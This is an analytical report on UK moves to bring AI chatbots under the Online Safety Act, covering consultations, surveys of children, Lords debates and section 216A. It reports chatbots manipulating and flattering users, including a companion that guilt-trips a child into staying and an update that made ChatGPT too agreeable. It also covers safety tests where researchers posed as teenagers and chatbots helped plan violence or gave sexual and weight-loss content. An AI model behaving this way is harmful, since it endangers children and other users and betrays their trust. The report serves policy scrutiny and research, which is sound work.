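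Google's change followed a newspaper report that the company had encouraged children to turn off parental controls. The committee's chair raised the report with Walden in January. In a letter that the chair quoted on 25 February, Google said a planned update would require a parent's approval before children could turn the controls off. It also said it had begun testing a system in the United States that uses machine learning to estimate users' ages. Neither measure was specific to chatbots, and the dispute over parental controls began before the plan.

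Badanes gave a clearer example of UK law changing a product. She said Microsoft had introduced age checks on its Xbox gaming service largely because of the Online Safety Act, and that they had caused some friction for parents and children. Xbox is not a chatbot, but the example suggests that a legal duty can lead a company to make changes it had not made on its own.

A company can reverse voluntary changes, apply them only in some countries, or decide for itself how well they work. Character.AI's restriction on under-18s goes further than the illegal content duties would for that group, because it removes a whole type of conversation, but it does nothing for adults who encounter illegal content. The duties would protect both groups, and Ofcom could enforce them.

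### Unclear scope

Before the plan, Baroness Boycott complained that some companies treated generative AI as a search service, and so as fully covered by the Act, while others argued the opposite (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

Graham Smith (2026), a lawyer who writes about internet regulation, explains in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* why the law should not leave such questions open. He says companies should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what they have to do, and that this is a basic principle of the rule of law and of European human rights law. The Act requires Ofcom's codes of practice to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what the measures involve. Smith was writing about the Act in general and did not discuss its extension to AI services.

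Industry respondents to the consultation feared that a broad legal definition of "chatbot" could discourage companies from testing or releasing products. Many ordinary products now have some conversational feature, and a company might be unsure whether the law covers its product.

Boycott drew the opposite conclusion from the same confusion, arguing that Parliament should settle the question because the public deserved to know exactly where the law applied. The government can do this through regulations under its new power. DCMS opened its consultation in December by asking which services the rules should cover, and included image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf.

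A broad rule can also be clearer than a narrow one. A rule for "any AI service that can produce illegal content" covers many services, but a company can usually tell whether it applies. techUK's test would cover far fewer, but companies and Ofcom could dispute whether a chatbot encourages "strong emotional attachment". The objection is therefore a better argument against vague drafting than against wide coverage, and ministers had not yet published the final wording.

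### Duties written for social media

Rei-Anderson and Fava had both argued that chatbots would need their own rules. Smith makes the related point that the Act, which was designed with large social networks in mind, will be a poor fit for many of the services it already covers, which include marketplaces, games, file-sharing sites and volunteer forums. Adding chatbots could make that mismatch worse.

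One company usually runs a social network, but with a chatbot, one company may train the model, a second may build a product with it, and a third may put that product on its platform. A duty to remove illegal posts leaves unclear which of them should stop the model from generating illegal content.

In response, ministers proposed a new class of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, Reuters reported in December. This would allow them to write duties for chatbots without treating them as social networks. The proposal largely meets the objection, but it also supports Fava's warning about complexity.

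The regulations will also have to settle questions of intent and control. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a speaker in the Lords on 18 March wanted them to remove any need to prove human intent behind AI-generated content and to define control "across the entire AI supply chain". The second demand is close to Microsoft's position that responsibility should follow control, so the company and its critics may disagree less about the principle than about how to apply it.

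The duties, as DCMS describes them, also address Walden's concern about users who defeat safeguards, because they require companies to assess and reduce risk, not to prevent every failure. A company with good safeguards could comply even if a determined user occasionally got past them, but one that had ignored a well-known weakness probably could not.

### The cost of complying

Large companies can hire lawyers and safety teams, but many online services are tiny. Smith cites the government's impact assessment for the original Act, which estimated that it would cover 25,000 UK providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. If ministers define AI services just as broadly, a small company that adds a chatbot to its website could face more paperwork than the danger justifies.

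In DSIT's consultation, 6% to 10% of answers to a question about the effects of age restrictions on chatbots mentioned higher costs or harm to innovation, particularly for smaller UK companies. Some respondents also warned that broad rules affecting communication inside games could make certain products less viable in Britain. DSIT's summary of these responses includes no estimate of compliance costs.

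The argument is weaker for the largest companies. Discussing the burden of following different AI rules in different countries, Badanes told the committee that "we are big companies; we will figure it out". She was more concerned that inconsistent rules might not make people safer.

The cost to small companies is a good reason to ask less of low-risk services, but a weaker reason to exempt every small provider. A small companion app with sexual roleplay may need more scrutiny than a large company's spreadsheet assistant. techUK itself rejected thresholds based on size because "some of the most harmful online spaces are not the largest ones". The Molly Rose Foundation had made much the same point in February.

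### UK law and American companies

Most of the companies on DSIT's list that make chatbots are American, and they offer much the same models around the world. Sherman told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Meta does not build separate models for the UK, France and the United States. If companies could meet a UK rule only by changing the underlying model, the rule might also affect what people in other countries, who had no say in the law, could ask or read. If every country made such rules, companies would have to follow many at once, and some might conflict.

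Smith also notes a perception in American politics that British and European online safety laws reach too far beyond their borders. Some respondents to DSIT's question about chatbot age limits worried about economic retaliation from the countries where the companies are based, but felt that regulation would be "worth it". Between 11% and 25% of answers to a separate question about requiring age checks on more platforms mentioned higher business costs or companies leaving the UK market.

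Supporters of the duties can reply that the Act regulates services offered to people in the UK, wherever the provider is based. The original impact assessment estimated that it would cover about 100,000 providers worldwide, so its reach abroad was deliberate. American companies that want British customers already follow British data protection rules. Exempting foreign providers would put UK companies at a disadvantage and leave out most of the chatbots that British people use.

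Companies can also vary a service by country without building a new model, by checking ages, filtering requests, blocking certain outputs or withdrawing a feature. On data protection, Sherman said that UK law required Meta to give people a tool for seeing the data it holds about them and that Meta offers this tool worldwide, but that it does not apply every European disclosure rule to British users. He also said that UK rules on designing services for children had strongly influenced Meta's protections for teenagers.

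These examples show that UK law can affect people in other countries, but the company often decides how far the effect spreads. Neither Sherman nor Badanes told the committee that Britain had no right to regulate their companies. Both wanted countries to make their rules more consistent, and Badanes suggested agreeing on international standards as a base. Ministers could do this and still require chatbot providers to reduce illegal content in the UK, but the risk of an American political response would remain.

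## The surveys, helpline reports and chatbot tests that campaigners relied on

Campaigners for tighter rules drew on surveys of children, tests in which researchers posed as teenagers, figures from the Childline helpline, a university report on violence against women, and several deaths and court cases. Most of the evidence about children is about them becoming emotionally attached to chatbots or trusting their advice. Ministers had promised in February only to consult on those problems, while their firm commitment covered illegal content.

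Much of the evidence also appeared after the announcement. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate and a team from Durham and Swansea universities published their studies in March 2026, and Ofcom released its latest figures in November. Internet Matters had published its survey earlier, in July 2025.

### How many children use chatbots

Internet Matters, an organisation that advises parents on online safety, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025. It reported in *Me, myself and AI* (2025) that 64% had used a chatbot, a figure that peers rounded to two-thirds in the House of Lords. General-purpose products were the most popular, with 43% of children having used ChatGPT, 32% Google's Gemini and 31% Snapchat's My AI. Far fewer had used the companion services Character.AI (8%) and Replika (2%). Among children aged 9 to 12, 58% had used a chatbot,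 although most of the services set a minimum age of 13.

Ofcom published newer research on 24 November 2026, under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). It had surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81% of children who use the internet said they had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* puts the adult figure at 64% and adds that 35% of children who use chatbots do so every day.

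The two accounts give different age ranges for the 81% figure. Children of the Digital Age, which teaches online safety in Ireland, gives 8 to 17, and Telecompaper gives 11 to 17. The difference matters because older children are more likely to have used chatbots. In the Internet Matters survey, 53% of children aged 9 to 11 had used one, compared with 67% of those aged 15 to 17.

Use has very probably grown since 2025, but the gap between the 64% and 81% figures is a poor measure of the increase. Internet Matters asked all children whether they had ever used a chatbot, while Ofcom asked internet users about the last six months. Internet Matters has better evidence of growth because it had asked about ChatGPT before, and the share of children using it rose from 23% to 43% in about 18 months.

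### How many children treat a chatbot as a friend

The most quoted Internet Matters figure, which peers also used, is that 35% of children who use chatbots say talking to one is like talking to a friend. The figure is 50% among vulnerable children. Internet Matters counted children as vulnerable if they had a formal plan or school support for special educational needs, or a physical or mental health condition that needed professional help. Its definition did not cover factors such as poverty or neglect.

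Both percentages cover only children who have used a chatbot, and 35% of users is about 22% of all the children surveyed. Only about 130 of the users were vulnerable, so the 50% figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. Even so, the gap between it and the 31% of other users who agreed is too wide to be due to chance.

The 35% is also the wrong number for how many children go to a chatbot looking for friendship. Internet Matters asked users separately why they had talked to one, and children could give several reasons:

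| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of child users, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Help with schoolwork | 42% |
| Finding information | 40% |
| Curiosity | 40% |
| Fun or escapism | 24% |
| Seeking advice | 23% |
| Just chatting | 18% |
| Wanting a friend | 6% |
| Emotional help or therapy | 3% |

Ofcom's results were similar. In its survey, 53% of child users had turned to chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. The 35% and 9% figures can both be right, because a child can find a chatbot friendly while using it for homework. Campaigners can fairly quote the 35% figure to show that chatbots seem human to children, but the 9% figure is a better estimate of how many seek companionship.

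Vulnerable children were four times as likely as others to say they had wanted a friend (16% against 4%). Nearly a quarter of them (23%) said they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to, compared with 12% of all child users. These are the survey's most worrying results, but a single survey can't show whether lonely children turn to chatbots, chatbots make children lonelier, or both. Internet Matters itself wrote that the long-term effects on children are unknown.

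In Internet Matters' focus groups with 27 regular chatbot users aged 13 to 17, some children described benefits. A 14-year-old boy liked having something to talk to when his friends were all offline or out. A 17-year-old boy had received sensible suggestions for coping with exam stress, such as breathing exercises and walks. Internet Matters recruited only regular users, so the groups provide little evidence about children who tried a chatbot and gave it up.

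Trust in chatbots was more common than friendship with them. Among child users, 51% were confident that a chatbot's advice was true, and 40% had no concerns about following it. Whether this trust is a problem depends on how good the advice is, which a survey of children cannot establish.

The government commissioned its own survey from the research company Savanta, which asked parents and children about the benefits and risks of chatbots and the case for AI-specific restrictions. Savanta reported the answers from its panel separately from those from people who responded through an open link, because people who choose to take part in a consultation often have stronger views than the public. Such surveys can show how much support a rule would have, but they provide little evidence of whether children need it.

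### Ofcom's paper on AI companions

On the same day as its survey, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on companion chatbots and what they could mean for online safety. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. A chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, and the risk may lie in how the exchange develops over weeks.

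Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle arguments with friends. Even if none of the replies contain anything prohibited, the child may stop talking to the friends themselves. The group adds that researchers have not yet established how often this happens or what it leads to.

The survey and the paper came out two weeks before the government opened its consultation on the chatbot power, too late to influence the February plan or that spring's votes in Parliament. The pattern the paper describes falls largely outside the consultation, which DCMS framed around illegal content.

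### Tests in which researchers posed as teenagers

Internet Matters also tested three chatbots, ChatGPT, My AI and Character.AI, every day for 17 days. Its researchers posed as a 15-year-old girl and a 12-year-old boy who had claimed to be 14 when signing up. They based their questions on earlier research with children and on advice from a child counsellor.

The results varied by product. When asked through the girl's profile where to turn for help with restrictive eating, ChatGPT gave a link to Childline. My AI declined to give specific weight-loss advice but did not suggest anywhere to get help. A character on Character.AI began giving advice on rapid weight loss before a filter cut it off. The next day, it sent an unprompted message asking whether the user was still thinking about her weight.

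The same chatbot could also respond differently to the same question. My AI once gave the 15-year-old's profile a sexually explicit answer, but another time it refused at first and then gave less detail. ChatGPT relaxed its restrictions on a similar question after the user said she had just turned 16. None of the three services checked a user's age beyond asking for it.

Internet Matters acknowledged that two profiles cannot represent all children and that adults may not write as children do. It called the findings indicative, which seems right because they show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails for real users.

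The Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, ran a larger test with the broadcaster CNN. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They gave the chatbots clues that the user might intend violence, in scenarios that included school attacks, political assassinations and bombings. CCDH published the results on 11 March 2026 as *Killer Apps*.

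Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports these results for individual products:

| Chatbot | Result in CCDH's test |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% of responses |
| Character.AI | Actively encouraged violence in seven cases |
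| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half of responses |
| Claude | Refused in more than half of responses and discouraged violence in 76% |

CCDH analysed more than 700 responses, or roughly 70 per chatbot if divided evenly. The accounts were set in the United States and Ireland, as IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* notes, so the test did not directly measure what a child in Britain would see. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings eyebrow-raising but apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour.

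The "eight in ten chatbots" figure doesn't measure the risk to children, because CCDH chose the questions and very few 13-year-olds ask a chatbot to help them plan an attack. The percentages also don't show how much more help the chatbots gave than the same person could have found with a search engine. Such results date quickly too. Internet Matters counted at least seven updates to ChatGPT during its own research, including one that OpenAI withdrew within days because it made the chatbot too agreeable.

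The most useful result for regulation is how much the products differed. Given the same scenarios, one helped every time and another usually tried to talk the user out of violence. This suggests that a company could prevent many of the failures with methods its competitors already use. A duty to take reasonable steps against illegal content can only work if such steps exist, and the test is good evidence that they do.

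Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, made a broader argument at a conference in April. "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one," he said, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026). He considered children particularly vulnerable. Counting chatbots' answers to questions about violence does little to test this claim about private influence over children.

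Campaigners had few chatbot tests to draw on before the Grok scandal. According to notes on CCDH's work published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety programme, research in this field tends to be reactive, as it was with Grok in January.

### "Invisible No More"

The broadest study, *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), covered women and girls of all ages. It examined how chatbots are involved in violence against them and where English law falls short. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, paid for the five-month project, which began in November 2025. The researchers reviewed existing studies, company policies and the law, interviewed 15 experts from women's organisations, technology and regulation, and discussed a draft at a workshop in March 2026.

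They divided the abuse into four types according to the chatbot's part in it:

- **Chatbot-driven:** the chatbot starts the abuse, for example by sending a user unwanted sexual messages.
- **Chatbot-enabled:** the chatbot helps a user to abuse someone else, for example with advice on stalking.
- **Chatbot-simulated:** the chatbot acts out abuse with the user, including roleplay of rape, incest or child sexual abuse.
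- **Chatbot-normalising:** the chatbot agrees with misogynistic statements or plays down violence.

The paper notes that chatbots may also sexually harass men and boys, since they are the main users of AI companions.

*Invisible No More* is stronger on the law and company policy than on how common the abuse is. Of the more than 2,300 studies reviewed, only 12 dealt with chatbots and violence against women. Half of the 12 were about Replika, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and only five were peer-reviewed. The review also found four recent policy reports that documented such abuse. *Invisible No More* attributes the shortage of research partly to researchers not recognising these harms as violence against women. Durham University (2026) listed the shortage among the main findings.

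The researchers did not interview any victims. They said that doing so safely would have taken more time, support and money than they had, and that many victims may not know a chatbot was involved. They relied instead on public testimony and on organisations such as Refuge, the domestic abuse charity, and the Revenge Porn Helpline. This is a defensible choice for a first study, but it means the evidence for some of the abuse is second-hand.

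They could examine company policies more directly. Character.AI's published rules, for example, ban grooming and sexual harassment, but the researchers found no public document governing the chatbot's part in abusive roleplay. They concluded that companies often treat abusive output as misuse by the customer, even when the chatbot could have refused. Published documents can show gaps in a company's promises, though unpublished safeguards might partly fill them.

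Retellings made it less clear who had produced the findings. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* (2026) attributed the research to Refuge, working with the two universities. Refuge contributed expertise and an interview, but the six authors were academics and an independent consultant. A reader of CARE's article might think that Refuge had counted cases among the women it supports.

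The team wanted the Online Safety Act to cover all chatbots and to apply all its duties to them, not only those on illegal content. It also proposed a new offence of dangerously deploying a chatbot, for companies that fail to take all reasonable steps to prevent harm. McGlynn (2026) announced the findings in *New Report on AI Chatbots and Violence Against Women* on 16 March, two days before the Lords approved the Kidron amendments. The launch took place in the House of Lords on 23 March.

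### What children told Childline

Between April and September 2025, Childline held 367 counselling sessions in which AI, chatbots or related terms came up. PoliticsHome, which obtained the data from the NSPCC, reported that this was more than four times the number in an earlier six-month period.

For comparison, the NSPCC counted more than 4,321 sessions about online harms of all kinds in the year to March 2026, up 30% from the year before. That year, 2,444 sessions were about online sexual abuse and exploitation. The chatbot sessions are not a subset of these totals, because a child may mention a chatbot while talking about something else, such as exams or a friendship.

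The 367 is a count of mentions, so it includes any child whom a chatbot had helped. Some of the rise may have come from chatbots sending children to the helpline, as ChatGPT did in the Internet Matters test. More children were also using chatbots by 2025, so more would mention them even if the risk to each child had stayed the same.

Childline's counsellors hear things that surveys and tests miss. In February, Chris Sherwood described a 14-year-old who had asked a chatbot about her eating and received inaccurate information. Her account is good evidence that this kind of harm occurs, but it can't show how common it is, because children decide for themselves whether to contact Childline and many never do.

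### Sewell Setzer and other individual cases

The best-known death in the debate is Sewell Setzer's. He was an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a Game of Thrones character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company in Florida in 2024. According to Internet Matters, she alleged that the chatbot engaged in abusive and sexual interactions with her son and encouraged him to take his own life. These allegations were not court findings.

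In Britain the case served mainly as a warning. It was one of the events that prompted Ofcom's open letter of November 2024. In 2025 Internet Matters cited it, alongside a British incident, as among those that had increased political scrutiny. In the British incident, which an MP described to the Commons in June 2025, a chatbot on the same service was alleged to have groomed a constituent's 12-year-old son.

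Both cases involve Character.AI, where users build and share chatbots. Ofcom considers that the Act already covered such chatbots, although Rei-Anderson disputes that it covers their private conversations. Setzer's death is therefore a stronger argument for rules on companion chatbots, whichever part of the Act they fall under, than for closing the gap around standalone chatbots.

McGlynn and colleagues cite the British criminal case of Jaswant Singh Chail, an adult who took a crossbow to a royal residence, intending to kill the Queen, after conversations with an AI companion he treated as a girlfriend. The case led the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law to examine which terrorist offences people might commit with generative AI.

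Security Management gives further examples from abroad. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months using a chatbot to work on a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a wounded child sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted the attacker. OpenAI had banned the attacker, who got around the ban by opening a second account.

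These cases make it hard to dismiss the CCDH test as purely artificial. But people who carry out attacks or take their own lives usually have several problems at once, and a chatbot's messages are often the best-preserved record of what they were thinking, so it is difficult to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Illegal content and other harms

The next table sorts the evidence by whether the February commitment on illegal content would have dealt with the harm. The judgments are approximate because much depends on the regulations.

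| Evidence | Main harm | Covered by the February commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters survey | Emotional attachment and misplaced trust | No |
| Internet Matters tests | Poor advice and sexual content unsuitable for children | Mostly not |
| Ofcom survey | Possible reliance on chatbots for company | No |
| Ofcom paper on companions | Unhealthy relationships that develop over time | Mostly not |
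| CCDH test | Help with planning violence | Partly |
| McGlynn and colleagues | Harassment, help with stalking, abusive roleplay and misogyny | Partly |
| Childline sessions | Various, including bad advice on eating | Unclear, but not the eating advice |
| Setzer lawsuit | Alleged encouragement of suicide, sexual interactions and dependence | Partly |

The CCDH scenarios fit the commitment best. The section 216A power covers the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which include terrorism. It would probably cover help with bombing a synagogue. It is less certain to cover help with a school attack that has no political or religious motive, because the law might not treat such an attack as terrorism.

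Stalking is also a priority offence, so the power could cover chatbots that help stalkers. Abusive roleplay is harder to classify legally. McGlynn and colleagues think existing offences of obscenity and misuse of a public communications network could apply to some of it, but they expect few prosecutions and want ministers to review the law. It is usually legal for a chatbot to agree with a misogynistic remark.

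Encouraging someone to take their own life is a crime in England and Wales, so any chatbot messages in the Setzer case that did so might count as illegal content. But the offence requires intent, and the Molly Rose Foundation questioned in February whether a chatbot can legally have any. The emotional dependence that the case is best known for is not illegal.

The children's safety duties could deal with some of the rest, such as dangerous weight-loss advice. They are less suited to a chatbot that is merely too attentive, since there may be no single message to object to. Ministers would need to limit features or children's access to address that.

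The Grok images and the criminal material that the Internet Watch Foundation had found on a chatbot platform were some of the best evidence for the illegal content duties. Unlike the surveys and chatbot tests, neither depended on a researcher's choice of questions or on how a child interpreted a survey.

Neither of the government's new powers protects adults who become dependent on a chatbot. McGlynn and colleagues cite a finding that one in three UK adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. They warn that reforms aimed only at children would neglect equally serious harm to adults.

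## Speeches and votes in the House of Lords, March and April 2026

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to give the government power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots by regulations. It also voted to regulate chatbots through a set of criminal offences drafted for Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party). The Commons rejected the offences on 14 April, and two days later Kidron lost a vote to keep them by 115 to 121. Only the government's power to extend the Act became law.

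Neither the Conservatives nor the Liberal Democrats had mentioned chatbots in their first statements in February, but both had to take a position in the Lords.

Kidron's campaign began before the government's plan. She told peers in October 2025 that she would use the Crime and Policing Bill to deal with chatbots that suggest or facilitate illegal activity, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Her first, narrower proposal would have made online services, including AI models, assess the risk that people could use them to create child sexual abuse images. In the version she moved in committee, an unregulated company that refused to reduce the risk would have faced a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its revenue. Peers rejected the proposal by 121 votes to 145 on 2 March, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and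 Policing Bill* (2026). The government tabled its own chatbot clause the same day.

### The two texts

Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, moved the government's clause, which became section 216A of the Online Safety Act. UK Parliament lists it as Amendment 429B, though CMS gave the number as 429A. Hanson and Levitt had explained that leaving the details to regulations would give the government time to consult on new risks and then act quickly.

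As enacted in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the clause lets ministers make regulations that apply the illegal content duties to AI services, with or without changes, and give Ofcom powers to demand information, charge fees and impose fines. The regulations may also redefine terms in the Online Safety Act, exempt particular kinds of service, and cover providers based abroad that have links to the UK.

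Kidron's Amendment 422D, which Parallel Parliament prints in full, contained three offences:

- creating or supplying a chatbot that produces language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, threatens national security, or encourages activity that threatens public safety
- supplying a chatbot that nobody has assessed for the risk of producing such content
- identifying such a risk and failing to reduce or manage it before releasing the chatbot

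The maximum sentence was five years in prison. Amendment 433 carried the same maximum, dealt with harm to children, and set out a longer risk assessment covering privacy, equal treatment and the choice of models and data.

| | Government's Amendment 429B | Kidron's 422D, 433 and linked amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Ministers may write duties later | Offences written into the Act |
| Services | Any internet service that can generate AI content | Generative AI that mimics a human or human conversation |
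| Harms | Illegal content and help with priority offences | Violence, threats to security or public safety, and harm to children |
| Enforcement | Ofcom | Criminal courts |
| Highest penalty | The Act's existing fines, if ministers apply them | Five years in prison |
| Companies abroad | Regulations can cover them | Out of reach, according to Hanson |

### A chatbot that makes a child dependent

Suppose a 13-year-old girl talks every night to a companion chatbot. It remembers what she confides and tells her it is lonely whenever she tries to leave, but it never generates anything illegal.

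The chatbot is an "AI service" under the government's clause, because it runs on the internet and generates content. But ministers may make regulations only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI in priority offences. The girl's dependence on the chatbot involves neither, so regulations under this power could not deal with it. They might help if the chatbot went on to encourage her to kill herself. Otherwise the government would have to rely on the other bill's separate power over children's access.

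Amendment 422D would not have helped her either, because it dealt with violence and security. Amendment 433 was meant for cases like hers. Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats, told peers that chatbots "guilt-trip users who try to end conversations". He said the amendments would ban such techniques and require chatbots to direct users to help when asked about health, suicide or self-harm (Parallel Parliament).

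Her parents could then have gone to the police. A prosecutor would still have had to prove that the chatbot's behaviour met the offence's definition, and to find a defendant whom a British court could try. The law would probably have done more good by giving companies a reason to remove such features before launch than through prosecutions.

### Kidron's objections to the government's clause

Kidron complained that the clause did not define a chatbot. Its wording was broad enough to cover almost any generative AI, but she said officials had told her they meant to narrow it in the regulations. They could not guarantee, she said, that the regulations would cover generative AI or search. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher who had signed Amendment 422D, pointed out that the clause defined AI only as "short for artificial intelligence". He preferred the definition in the European Union's AI Act,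 which describes how an AI system works.

Hanson replied that the government had deliberately drawn the clause broadly. He said no stable technological line separated one category of chatbot from another, as de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* for the broadcaster LBC. He had a point, because Kidron's definition depended on whether a service imitated a person and could have missed an image generator with no conversational features. But Hanson did not tell companies or parents which services the government would regulate, and the one-line definition of AI is still in the Act.

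Her second complaint was that the clause covered only illegal harms. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat, thanked the government for acting on illegal content but said it "cannot stop there". According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, she said Childline was hearing of false mental health diagnoses and of chatbots telling abused children that they had not been abused. Hanson defended the clause as a way to deal with illegal content, and the government did not widen it.

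Kidron went too far when she said the clause ignored chatbots' willingness to plan many crimes, because it covers the use of AI to "facilitate" priority offences. In a written answer of 13 April on the misuse of AI for crimes including stalking and harassment, Hanson presented the power as part of the government's response (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Kidron's criticism does apply to crimes not on the Act's priority list.

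She also said that parents had nowhere to turn. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person they can pursue. In April, Hanson replied about giving Parliament a chance to examine the regulations but did not address this point. The power lets ministers require AI companies to accept reports and complaints about illegal content, as social networks already must. Parents could then complain to the company, but it would be judging its own product.

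Kidron said the clause merely added duties to an enforcement system that was already too slow. Hanson answered that chatbots would come within Ofcom's "considerable enforcement toolkit". Kidron also told peers that the Act had produced only one fine, of £55,000, but Ofcom had issued six by January. Her complaint about speed was better founded, given how long the investigation into X would take.

Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, one of the few Labour peers to support her, congratulated Hanson on going further than he had seen this government go before (Parallel Parliament). But he thought Ofcom was applying the Online Safety Act too slowly and with too little ambition, and that giving a minister more powers would not fix a flaw in the Act's design.

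### The Liberal Democrats' four conditions

Clement-Jones said his party would vote for Kidron's amendments. If the amendments failed, it would consider supporting the government's clause only in return for four binding assurances. The Act allows ministers to meet most of these assurances but requires very little.

| What Clement-Jones asked for | What the Act and ministers provided |
|---|---|
| A "super-affirmative" procedure for major policy choices | An ordinary vote in each House, plus a promise to share drafts |
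| A duty on companies to document their technical designs and share them with Ofcom | Regulations may give Ofcom powers to demand information |
| No need to prove human intent, and a definition of control across the supply chain | Regulations may change definitions and how rules on illegal content apply |
| No change to the legal position of services that are not AI services | Regulations must serve the power's AI purposes, but there is no separate ban |

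Under a super-affirmative procedure, ministers publish a draft and must consider Parliament's comments on it before they ask for approval. On 16 April Hanson promised to show draft regulations to the relevant select committees, opposition spokespeople and Kidron before laying them. This was a concession, but he did not put it in the Act, and ministers can still ignore the comments.

The condition about intent deals with the problem the Molly Rose Foundation identified in February. Ministers can now change the legal test for AI-generated content.

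### Who would go to prison?

Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, found both proposals "wanting". He asked whether Kidron's offences would apply to the engineer who developed a chatbot, the employee who put it online, the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive. He also asked whether Apple would be guilty if its App Store listed a chatbot that someone then misused.

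Amendment 422D did not settle this. It applied to anyone who created, supplied or "otherwise" made available a chatbot, which could well include an app store. Its first offence also depended on what the chatbot produced, regardless of how careful the company had been, so a company that had assessed every risk might still have committed a crime because of one bad answer.

Hanson shared this concern. According to de Wolfe, he objected that the offences would criminalise people without requiring intent or knowledge. In April he added that the offences could catch people who had acted in good faith and would not focus on the worst conduct.

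Kidron's supporters had a stronger case on risk assessment. The Bishop of Oxford (Church in Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026) compared chatbots with cars, aeroplanes and washing machines, which companies may not sell unless they meet adequate safety standards. Another peer said a plastic bath duck got a better risk assessment than a chatbot. A third rejected the argument that the assessment was too burdensome, saying companies would only have to identify and understand the risks of a technology they themselves called transformational.

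These are good reasons to make companies test their products, but weaker reasons to imprison someone over a single output. McGlynn and colleagues proposed an offence for companies that fail to take all reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would have avoided much of this problem. Kidron told Davies she was willing to work with both sides of the House over the following weeks to improve her wording.

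Hanson's other main objection was that the offences would apply only to companies in the UK. This was a serious weakness because most of the large chatbot companies are American. Ofcom's powers, by contrast, can apply to foreign companies.

But the government was willing to use criminal law against some AI suppliers. The same bill made it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, which use AI to create fake intimate images. In Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said this offence and the Online Safety Act would together effectively ban such tools. She also proposed making it a crime for a service to defy certain Ofcom decisions on removing intimate images. Senior executives could be liable for that offence.

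Ministers were therefore willing to combine criminal offences with regulation for intimate images, but told peers that doing the same for chatbots would create a confusing parallel regime. The best defence of this distinction is that a nudification tool has one harmful purpose, while a chatbot has thousands of uses, most of them lawful. This difference is a reason to draft a chatbot offence narrowly, but it does not show that every such offence would be a mistake.

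### The argument over Henry VIII powers

MPs and peers can amend a bill line by line. Under section 216A, a minister drafts regulations, and each House votes once on whether to accept them but cannot change the text.

On 3 March, Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, called the power "extremely wide" in *Round 2* (2026). He asked what MPs should do if they agreed with only some of a set of regulations. He doubted that they would have enough time or independent information, and thought they might have to depend on briefings from the government or lobby groups. Ofcom could help, he wrote, but it appeared to see its job as applying the rules, not commenting on proposed ones. Hall did not argue that such powers were necessarily wrong, given how fast technology changes, but he objected that this one had too few safeguards.

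Hall also noticed that ministers could in principle use the power to create new criminal offences, and suggested amending the clause to prevent this. The enacted section contains no such exclusion, so ministers may be able to create a chatbot offence by regulations, but only to reduce harm from illegal content or priority offences. They had earlier told peers to reject the chatbot offence Kidron proposed.

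Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, had recently served on the committee that examines regulations for the Lords. He called the quality of much of this legislation "lamentable" and said departments often sent it to Parliament without a useful explanation or any assessment of its effects. He was not impressed by the several Online Safety Act instruments the committee had seen in the past year. His account is some of the best evidence on this question because he has watched how departments use such powers.

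Davies called the clause "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers". Russell welcomed the Conservatives' position but said they had been extremely good at introducing such powers when in government.

Several critics worried less about the present ministers than about their successors:

- Davies said a future Reform UK government might use the power to remove all regulation of AI.
- Colville asked how a government in thrall to technology companies might abuse it.
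- Open Rights Group feared that a Reform government could make people show ID to see LGBTQ content.

The last example concerned the separate power in the children's bill. In Open Rights Group's *MPs give ministers powers to restrict entire Internet*, James Baker said the power transferred decisions from Parliament and Ofcom to ministers. Section 216A would be poorly suited to abolishing AI regulation, since ministers may use it only to reduce certain risks of harm. A government that disliked regulation could more easily write generous exemptions or make no regulations at all.

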